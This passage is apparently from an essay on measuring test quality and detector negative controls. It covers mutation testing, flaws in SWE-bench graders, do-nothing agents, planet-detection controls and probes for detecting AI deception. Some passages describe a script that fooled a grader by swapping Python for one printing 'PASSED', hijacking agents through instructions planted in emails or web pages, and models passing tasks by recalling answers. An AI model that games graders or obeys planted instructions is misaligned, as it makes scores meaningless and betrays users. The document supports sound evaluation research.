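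Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the idea of pseudo-tested methods in 2016 and found that they made up 6% to 53% of the methods in the projects they studied. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the work on 21 Java projects, leaving out trivial methods and those that no test ran. Every project had some pseudo-tested methods, with rates from 1% to 46%, and they made up 2,540 of the 28,808 methods overall (9%). Commons Collections had 40 among 1,232 (3%), so the ensureCapacity case comes from one of the better-tested projects.

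Most people would expect a test to fail if the method it runs does nothing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues show several ways that a test can pass anyway:

- A test in Commons Codec called a method on a list of word pairs and never checked the answers. When the researchers added the check, they discovered that one of the pairs in the test was itself wrong.
- A method in Commons IO should write the same data to two places. The test compared the two places with each other. With the method's body deleted, both were empty, so they matched.
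- A method in Commons Collections should raise an error because the operation isn't supported. The test accepted the error if it came, but also passed if nothing happened.

The developers of these three projects accepted the researchers' corrections. But when Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing.

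Extreme mutation is also coarse. It would find no problem with the shipping function's tests, because the test at 20 fails if the function always returns 0, yet two ordinary mutants of that function survived. But ordinary mutation can miss problems that extreme mutation finds. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the tests caught all 69 ordinary mutants of one method, but no test failed when the researchers deleted the method's body. All 69 mutants crashed the program, and a crash makes a test fail even if the test has no useful oracle, so a mutation score of 100% can come entirely from crashes.

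### Do mutants resemble real faults?

The survival rate of mutants is a fair estimate of how often faulty programs pass the tests, but only if mutants are about as hard to catch as real faults. Mutation testing relies here on the *coupling effect*, which *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes as the idea that tests that catch simple faults will very probably catch complex ones too.

This assumption matters because many real faults aren't simple. In *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues cite a study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX, of which only 21% were simple. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two more studies, in which over 70% and over 50% of real faults involved more than two places in the code.

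In an early study, Andrews (2005) concluded that generated mutants are similar to real faults, and that faults planted by hand seem to be harder to catch than either. Ahmed and colleagues object that the conclusion about real faults came from a single program.

Just and colleagues had much more data, with 230,000 mutants and 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared pairs of test suites that differed by a single test. One suite missed the fault, and the other caught it because of a new or improved test. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the suite that catches the fault should also catch more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults.

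Some of that success comes from coverage alone, since a test that runs new code will catch some of the mutants in it. The better suite caught more mutants in 94% of the comparisons where the extra test ran new code, and in 59% of those where it didn't. When the extra test ran no new code, the improvement was small, about two mutants on average.

Papadakis and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion. They sampled thousands of test suites for C and Java programs and compared each suite's mutation score with whether it caught a particular real fault. Among suites of different sizes, most of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. One reason may be that the score mainly counted irrelevant mutants. For most faults, at least one mutant behaved much like the real fault, but such mutants were less than 1% of the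 total.

Those low correlations probably make mutation testing look worse than it is. Papadakis and colleagues correlated a score with a yes-or-no outcome while holding size fixed, and Chen and colleagues criticised both choices. In a more positive analysis of the same data, Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were better at catching the fault, by an average of 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. These averages exclude the faults for which a high score made no significant difference (93 of 231 in Java and 9 of 68 in C).

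Ahmed and colleagues avoided the question of suite size by looking at individual pieces of code in 49 projects and counting later bug fixes. Mutation score was only weakly related to the number of fixes, but code with a score of at least 75% needed about half as many fixes as code with a lower score. Code run by at least one test also needed about half as many fixes as code run by none, and coverage takes much less effort to measure.

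*RTLReviewBench* (2026) also provides some direct evidence that mutants are too easy. It asked twelve AI models to review hardware designs, some with real bugs that language models had written and some with mutations. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Testing these reviewers with mutants alone would have underestimated their false acceptances by a factor of about three. The result may not carry over to test suites, because tests run the code instead of reading it, and a swapped symbol that looks odd to a reviewer isn't necessarily easier for a test to catch.

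A list of surviving mutants is more useful than a mutation score. Each survivor that isn't equivalent to the original program is a specific fault the tests would miss, whereas a score of 90% doesn't mean the suite would catch 90% of real faults.

### Tests written by language models

Language models now write many *unit tests*, which each check one small piece of a program. Developers often judge these tests by their coverage, which can be badly misleading. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which the tests for one Java function had 100% line and branch coverage but caught only 4% of the mutants.

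Another of their functions checks whether a date is valid. It rejects a day below 1, and one mutant changes "below 1" to "1 or below", so that it wrongly rejects 1 April. The model, Llama-3.3, tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, where both versions give the same answers, so the mutant survived. The shipping example had the same gap, with no test at 50. Wang and colleagues then gave the model a list of the surviving mutants and asked for tests to catch them. With this feedback, the tests scored 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of programming problems.

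*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) is a larger study of whether such scores reflect a suite's ability to catch real bugs. The researchers had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a bug. They began by showing the models the repaired version. A suite caught the bug if it contained a test that passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one. This setup imitates a common use of tests, protecting working code against later mistakes.

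Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.863. The correlation for branch coverage was nearly the same, at 0.861, so someone choosing between models could use coverage to save time. Both figures come from only 13 data points, some of which are the same model run in two modes. Within the tests of a single model, both correlations were weak. A high score is therefore a reasonable sign of a good model but little help in deciding which of that model's suites to trust.

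Zhao and colleagues then showed the models the buggy versions instead. Coverage was now at most weakly related to catching the bug, even between models. Mutation testing didn't apply, because it requires every test to pass on the program before it is mutated, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that program.

One of the buggy methods compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if they are stored as different types of object, but it returned false. A model given this code wrote a test that required the result to be false. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls tests like this "fault-enforcing".

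Tests that enforce a fault can still earn a good mutation score. Suppose the shop's programmer had mistakenly typed > instead of ≥, and a model had read the code and written a test requiring an order of 50 to pay 5. All the tests pass. When the mutation tool changes > to ≥, the test at 50 fails, and the tool counts the mutant as caught even though it is the correct program.

Even tests of working code regularly miss certain kinds of input. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 test suites that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. About 72% were usable. Where a function took a true-or-false input, the tests tried each value more than 93% of the time. They tried an empty input in 38.8% of the cases where one was possible, a missing value (null) in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. These last three figures may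 be somewhat low, because the analysis could not determine 29.3% of the inputs.

The tests were weakest on code that handles errors. When Shi and colleagues deleted the contents of a catch block, which runs after an error, the tests caught the change only 10% of the time. Human programmers also tend to test ordinary cases and neglect unusual ones, so the models may have learned this pattern from them.

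### Faults that no mutant represents

A mutation score has the same basic weakness as coverage because it depends on a list that somebody chose. The shipping suite scored 100% on the original four mutants once it had the test at 50. But a fifth mutant, which changes 50 to 40, survives because it gives the right fee at 20, 50 and 80, even though it would ship an order of 45 free. A test at 49 would catch it, but none of the original four mutants would have led the programmer to write one.

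Real tools have larger gaps. Shi and colleagues used PIT, a popular mutation tool for Java, and found that its operators produced mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. They wrote an operator that deletes such statements, which raised the figure to 98.2%. The tests caught fewer than half of the new mutants. A mutation score based only on PIT's own operators would have barely reflected this weakness.

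Better operators can close some of these gaps. In the study by Just and colleagues, 95 of the 357 real faults had no mutant coupled to them. For 25 of these, a stronger version of an existing operator would have helped. In one, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, a mistake that an operator that swaps similar library functions could imitate. Another 7 faults needed a new operator. For the remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the faults, the researchers found no suitable operator. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few mistakes in algorithms and data structures.

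Mutation operators can only change code that exists. Suppose the shop also wanted to charge for shipping on all furniture, but the programmer forgot to add that rule. Deleting a statement can imitate forgotten code, but this program has no statement about furniture to delete. Even if the suite caught every mutant that any tool could generate, a sofa costing 900 would still ship free. To find this fault, someone has to compare the program with the shop's own rules.

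## What audits of AI coding benchmarks found

AI companies compare their coding models on benchmarks that grade programs by running tests, so weak tests can distort a published score. The best-known is SWE-bench, from 2023. Each of its tasks comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and the developers later fixed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a *patch*. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix, the *reference patch*, is applied. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, and check that features that already worked still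 do. A patch solves the task only if every test passes.

In 2024, OpenAI released a smaller version of SWE-bench called SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. SWE-Bench Pro is a similar but harder benchmark, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

### Why tests for one fix judge others badly

The developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and had no reason to consider the many other patches that AI models would later submit. Each task therefore comes with one positive control, the reference patch, and one negative control, the old code. The tests easily reject the old code because it makes no attempt at a fix, but they may well accept a patch that fixes only half of the problem.

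The tests can also fail a correct patch that works differently from the reference patch. This makes a model look worse than it is, while passing incorrect patches makes it look better.

EvalPlus (2023) gave older benchmarks of short, self-contained functions about 80 times as many tests and found incorrect solutions that the original tests had accepted. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting fall in pass rates at 15–20%.

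### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for two weaknesses in the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A *coverage gap* is code that the fix affects but no test runs. A *semantic blind spot* is wrong behaviour that the tests miss, even though they run the code, because they try too few inputs or check too little.

One task asks for a change to how Django, a system for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The new method uses a Python function that accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues added a test with a number as the password, and all 25 failed. A careful programmer could have found the restriction by looking up the Python function, though a strict reader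 might call the new test unfair because the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

The first of the method's two stages deals with coverage gaps. The language model GPT-5 reads the task, the reference patch and the original tests, then writes more tests. It loosens any new tests that only the reference patch would pass, such as tests that require an exact error message. Next, a program identifies nearby lines that affect the patched code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

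The second stage addresses blind spots with a form of mutation testing in which GPT-5 writes the mutants. Each mutant is meant to be a plausible but wrong patch that passes the original tests. In one task, a file reader had to accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed every test. A vote among three model judgements decides whether each mutant is wrong or just another way of writing the correct patch. GPT-5 then adds tests to reject wrong mutants that passed and loosens any tests that correct ones failed.

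Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved the agent down to fifth place.

Tests written to increase coverage contributed little to this result. GPT-5's first batch of tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised that count only to 198, while adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251, half of the benchmark.

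Li and colleagues used a separate method, called PROBE, and also found weak tests in 385 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (77%). For each of these tasks, they produced at least one wrong version of the reference patch that passed all the original tests. Standard mutation operators, such as swapping "equal" and "not equal", produced such versions for only 50 tasks, while a language model produced them for 380. Ordinary mutation testing would therefore have made these tests look much stronger than they are.

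They examined 77 of the weak tasks to find out why. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, the tests skipped part of the patched code, and in 13 they ran it but checked too little. The other six depended on something in the computer's environment, such as a password already stored on it.

The two methods give different estimates of how much weak tests inflate scores. The agent that started at 78.8% fell to 62.2% with the SWE-ABS tests but only to 72.4% with the PROBE tests. Either PROBE missed many wrong patches or SWE-ABS rejected some correct ones, and both probably happened to some extent.

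### Are the new tests fair?

Tests that reject more patches can also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. One task was to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displays a certain kind of data. The reference patch also happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required this. A patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

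Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They call 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, a false-negative rate. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the accepted patches. This figure is safer than 19.78% because almost a quarter of the rejections came from tasks where GPT-5's first tests were unfair.

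Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the patches that the new tests rejected and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. In one task, Django should have shown a "Save as new" button to anyone with permission to add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, so it hid the button from some people who should have seen it. This review is weak evidence that the rejections were fair, because classifying the patches by error assumes that each one has an error.

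Li and colleagues checked directly whether the PROBE tests reject valid patches. Two of them examined 66 patches that the tests had rejected and judged all of them invalid, although they also describe one rejection as ambiguous. Their filters may have helped to prevent unfair rejections. They rewrote the reference patch in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. They then used a language model to screen out tests that seemed tied to the reference patch. The filters removed 23% of the candidate tests. Renaming variables doesn't produce a different way of fixing the bug, however, so only the model's screening could catch a test that wrongly rejects a different fix.

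An earlier study, PatchDiff, was much less conclusive. According to Wu and colleagues, it searched for inputs on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the reference patch. Reviewers examined 77 patches with such differences and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. A difference in behaviour doesn't show which patch is wrong if the task description doesn't specify the correct behaviour. The original tests clearly accept many wrong patches, but the exact share depends partly on how reviewers classify the uncertain cases.

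### Correct patches that fail

The benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. In one task, a date field on a web page crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The task is only to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values instead would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common tests that reject correct fixes are. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the task but not the tests, and to decide whether every correct fix by these developers would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models did. By this measure, 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro were too strict. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, both models flagged 89% of the overly strict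 ones and 4% of the fair ones.

False rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. When a patch fails, someone has to compare it with the task description to determine whether the patch or the test is wrong.

To test their verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests flagged as too strict, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these patches were probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap is good evidence that the flagged tests were stricter than the tasks justified.

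Counting them all would raise the top 30 agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, whereas the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 14.56 points on average. In a total score, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 80 of those patches are wrong, and it fails the other 100, but 50 of those patches are correct. It has actually solved 320 + 50 = 370 tasks, or 74%. The reported score of 80% is six points too high, but 130 of the 500 verdicts are wrong.

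### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of an audit of 138 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test required a function named get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task's tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them.

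The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct patches are especially likely to end up in such a group. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed, or 16%.

Choosing tasks this way also hides false acceptances. A task with weak tests is easy to pass, so o3 would usually have passed it, and the engineers would not have looked at it. An audit that starts from failures can find overly strict tests but will miss most weak ones.

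Overly strict tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a setting called edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django added this setting around version 4.1. A pass on such a task is better evidence that the model has seen the answer than that it can write good code.

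OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but soon audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, to July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

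The other 445 tasks got no deeper review, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If a tenth of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have given an estimate. It would also have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken, which is hard to judge when they see only tasks the filter flagged. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

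The agents and the engineers differed most over weak tests, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because reviewers who only read the tests have to imagine which wrong patches might pass. SWE-ABS writes some of these patches and runs them. Yu and colleagues also tried it on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one coding agent had passed, and the new tests rejected a previously accepted patch in 97 of them (65%). That figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because SWE-ABS counts a task if even one patch is rejected, and some of its new tests may be unfair.

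In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89. Just over half of these 480 changes concerned the grading software and its setup, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 141 tasks, the main problem was a test that required something the task didn't state, and in 34 it was weak tests. One of those 34 involved a new cache, which should store data for later use. Its tests covered only the cases where something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything passed.

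After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. This suggests that the benchmark had caused many of strong models' remaining failures. Dan and colleagues dealt with the weak tests they found mainly by removing the tasks, and they strengthened the tests in only one task. Any weak tests they missed are still in the benchmark and could accept incorrect patches, so the share of correct patches may be lower than 99.4%.

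### An agent that does nothing

The easiest negative control to run on a benchmark is an agent that does nothing. It can't have the skill the benchmark measures, so any task it passes is flawed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which AI agents deal with customers of an airline or a shop. After each conversation, the grader compares the company's database with the state it should be in. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and reports a test of an agent that returned only empty responses. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o had passed.

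A do-nothing agent can pass some of the airline tasks because some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules, refuses and leaves the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent also leaves it unchanged, and the grader can't distinguish the two because it examines only the final result. The effect depends on how many tasks require no change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent passes only 5 of the shop's 115 tasks.

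Some newer benchmarks publish results for a do-nothing agent as a control. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that such an agent passed none of its 397 tasks. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the tests catch wrong answers, because doing nothing is the easiest wrong answer to reject. An empty patch fails every SWE-bench task by design, since some of the tests must fail on the old code, but Li and colleagues still got a wrong patch past the tests in 77% of the tasks they tried.

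As a slightly more active control, Dan and colleagues wrote a script to attack the grader. It left the project's code unchanged but replaced the computer's Python program with one that prints "PASSED". The script earned full marks because the original grader ran on the same system that the agent had just used. They now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the system before grading it.

### How to audit a grader

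These steps look for both kinds of error:

1. Run the reference solution and a do-nothing agent on every task. The reference solution must pass and the do-nothing agent must fail. If either result is wrong, check the grading software as well as the tests. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which repairing the program that reads the test results changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.
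2. Write several plausible but wrong solutions to each task, by hand or with a language model. Each one that passes is a false acceptance.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution to solve the task from its description. Dan and colleagues had an engineer do this for each set of instructions that they repaired. If a correct solution fails, it is a false rejection.
4. Back up every suspected error with a concrete example. In an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training AI agents, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counted a test as too strict only after it had rejected an actual alternative fix. Where the task description doesn't settle who is right, record the case as uncertain.
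5. Repair the tests or the description, and run all the correct and wrong solutions again. Loosening a test can let wrong solutions through, and tightening it can shut correct ones out.
6. Audit a random sample of the tasks that nobody suspected, to estimate how many problems the search missed.
7. Regrade a fixed set of stored solutions with the old and new tests, as *CodeAssay* (2026) did. Report how many passes became failures and how many failures became passes, because the change in the total score can hide both.

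Running an alternative fix shows that the tests reject it, but not that the fix is correct. The SWE-Gym audit therefore had two families of AI models review each other's examples on 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models had disagreed or were unsure. After debate, the models cleared 171 of the tasks.

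## Choosing negative controls for a detector

A benchmark's negative controls can be easy, like an agent that does nothing, or hard, like a plausible wrong patch. The same is true of a detector's. A spam filter that never flags a letter from the user's grandmother might still flag every receipt from an online shop. The receipt is a *hard negative*, a negative control that closely resembles what the detector should flag, in this case an advertisement. If a test set contains few hard negatives, a poor detector can get an excellent score.

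### A planet detector that did no better than chance

When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, and the dip repeats on every orbit. The TESS space telescope records the brightness of stars over time, and astronomers search these records, called light curves, for such dips. Many dips have other causes, such as an eclipsing binary, which is a pair of stars that take turns blocking each other's light.

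Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*, trained a small neural network to score light curves by how much they resemble that of a planet with a very short orbit. The paper measures performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC or AUROC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose two planets (positives) score 0.9 and 0.6, and two binary stars (negatives) score 0.7 and 0.2. The planet scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

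The network reached 0.97 on 250 confirmed planets and 263 eclipsing binaries from a catalogue. Pagés Navarrete then kept the same network and the same planets but replaced the binaries with 253 real false positives, and the AUC fell to 0.50. Two more tests used a smaller set of planets:

| Planets | Negative controls | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 263 catalogued binaries | 0.97 | 0.951–0.985 |
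| 250 | 253 real false positives | 0.50 | 0.446–0.549 |
| 111 | 263 catalogued binaries | 0.98 | 0.960–0.989 |
| 111 | 253 real false positives | 0.61 | 0.553–0.668 |

The real false positives came from a list of planet candidates. Each had passed automatic filters and a human review before follow-up observations showed that it wasn't a planet. Obvious binaries don't reach that list because the reviewers remove them. In at least 42% of the false positives that Pagés Navarrete examined (61 of 145), the dip came from a different star whose light had mixed with the target's. This happens often because each TESS pixel covers a lot of sky. A light curve doesn't record where in the image a dip came from.

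These samples are large enough to establish the collapse. The interval for the second test ends at 0.55, which rules out any useful ability to reject this kind of false positive. The samples provide weaker evidence about smaller effects. Pagés Navarrete concludes that the choice of planets made little difference and says that the intervals overlap widely. They do for the binaries, but against the real false positives they narrowly fail to overlap (0.549 and 0.553). The choice of planets therefore probably mattered somewhat, but it mattered far less than the choice of negatives.

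The result applies to one simple network. The leading planet classifiers already train and test on real false positives. When Pagés Navarrete did the same, the AUC rose to 0.80 ± 0.06, which may be close to the limit for this network. If 42% of the negatives look exactly like planets and the network separates the rest perfectly, the AUC is 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.79. This estimate is rough because the light curves contain some clues about which dips came from neighbouring stars. Pagés Navarrete therefore added a separate check that uses the images to find where the dip came from.

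### Four steps for building a set of controls

1. List the ways a case can lack the target property. For a planet detector, these include an eclipsing binary, an eclipse in a neighbouring star, a star whose own brightness varies and a fault in the instrument.
2. Collect controls for each item on the list. Cases that fooled an earlier stage of the process are especially useful, as the rejected planet candidates were.
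3. Match the controls to the positives on everything except the target property, so that the detector can't separate them by something irrelevant.
4. Report the false-alarm rate separately for each family of controls.

Matching often goes wrong when the controls are artificial. An earlier version of the planet detector was trained on artificial binaries that all had narrow, V-shaped dips. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on artificial data but found fewer than 25% of the real planets, because it had learned to classify narrow dips as binaries and many real planets with short orbits also produce them. Pagés Navarrete then gave the artificial binaries the same range of dip shapes as the planets, leaving two physical differences: a second dip halfway through the orbit and a change in brightness between eclipses. The corrected network found 93.6% of the planets, with false alarms on 4.6% of the catalogued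 binaries. The same network later scored 0.50, so good matching within one family did not help with a family missing from the controls.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in AI security. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the ordinary ones. A rule that only searches for those phrases has an AUC of 0.998 without checking what the agent did.

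Failed attacks are better matched controls for this rule. In these runs, the agent encountered the planted instructions, but the attacker didn't achieve their goal. The phrases appear in 94.7% of these runs, so the rule would raise a false alarm on almost all of them.

### Controls must share the suspected source of bias

Epidemiologists have a precise version of the matching step. Suppose a study finds that people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die in winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. To tell which, researchers could look at deaths from falls, which a flu vaccine shouldn't prevent. If vaccinated people also die less often from falls, better general health probably explains at least part of the original result.

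In 2010, Lipsitch and colleagues set out two conditions for a negative control, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates them. The control must have no causal link to what is being studied, and it must share the suspected sources of bias. In a vaccine study, deaths from lightning would meet the first condition, because a vaccine can't prevent them. But general health has little effect on who gets struck, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people would probably die from lightning equally often even in a biased study. Bots and colleagues say that a variable that fails the second condition can't serve as a negative control.

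A negative control for a detector must lack the target property but have the feature that might mislead the detector. The catalogued binaries had no planet, but many had a second dip or a dip far deeper than any planet causes. So testing the network on them couldn't show whether it would mistake a faint, diluted eclipse for a planet.

The second condition is useful only if somebody suspects a particular bias. Bots and colleagues also describe a method by Schuemie and colleagues that works without such a suspicion. It estimates the typical error from the results of many controls (37 and 67 in the two original examples). The nearest equivalent for a detector is a large random sample of the cases it will be used on. This sample can reveal problems that nobody suspected, but it will contain few examples of any rare kind of hard negative.

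Even a well-chosen control can give false reassurance. The paper *Negative controls* points out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel and make a result look unbiased.

Matching can also go too far. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns that matching patients on something on the path from cause to disease can introduce bias. A detector's builders could make a similar mistake by matching controls to targets on the features that distinguish them. If the artificial binaries had also lacked a second dip and a change in brightness between eclipses, the network could not have told them from planets.

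### How an average hides hard negatives

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 negative controls, 950 easy and 50 hard. The detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the easy controls (about 1) and 40% of the hard ones (20), so the developer reports a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

A customer then uses the detector where half the negatives are hard. Among 1,000 negatives, the 500 easy ones produce at most about one false alarm, but the 500 hard ones produce 200. The customer's false-alarm rate is 20%, almost ten times the reported figure, although the detector is the same.

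The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall false-alarm rate = (share of easy cases × rate on easy cases) + (share of hard cases × rate on hard cases)

If the developer had published the 0.1% and 40% rates separately, the customer could have weighted them by their own mix and predicted the 20%. The 2.1% alone isn't enough for this. Testing on 100,000 controls with the same mix would only measure the 2.1% more precisely.

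Each family also has to be large enough to give a useful estimate by itself. If 20 of 50 hard controls cause false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate on hard controls runs from about 28% to 54%, so the customer's overall rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 27%. Adding hard controls would narrow that range, while adding easy ones would barely affect it.

### Rare targets and false alarms

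A detector can also disappoint because its target is rare. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If p is the share of cases that have the target property, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector of hijacked agents on 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. The detector had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. On this test set, about 80% of its alarms were correct.

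Real attacks are likely to be much rarer. If 2% of sessions are attacked, 1,000 sessions contain 20 attacks, and the detector catches about 15 of them. It also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions. Precision is 7.6%, or roughly 12 false alarms for every correct one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1.6% of harmless sessions while catching 77% of the attacks.

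Precision also depends on the mix of negatives. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. If 2% of sessions are attacked, precision is 11.7% when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all hard negatives. The AUC does not reflect how rare attacks are, because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, however common each is.

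Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven evaluations of similar detectors. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with harmless cases, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. They recommend reporting precision at several realistic attack rates and the false-alarm rate for each class of negative.

### What honest controls for deception probes contain

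A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a neural network's activations. AI safety researchers train probes to detect deception, hoping to catch a language model's lies even when its text looks innocent. They produce the honest controls for these probes in quite different ways.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a common design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced. The model is given the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales, under two instructions. The honest instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive one replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researchers leave out the activations for the last few words so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

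The two statements in an instruction pair have identical wording, but the instructions differ, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction instead of a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with responses that stated nothing and so couldn't be lies. Probes still identified which instruction the model had received. A high AUC on instruction pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe detects lies.

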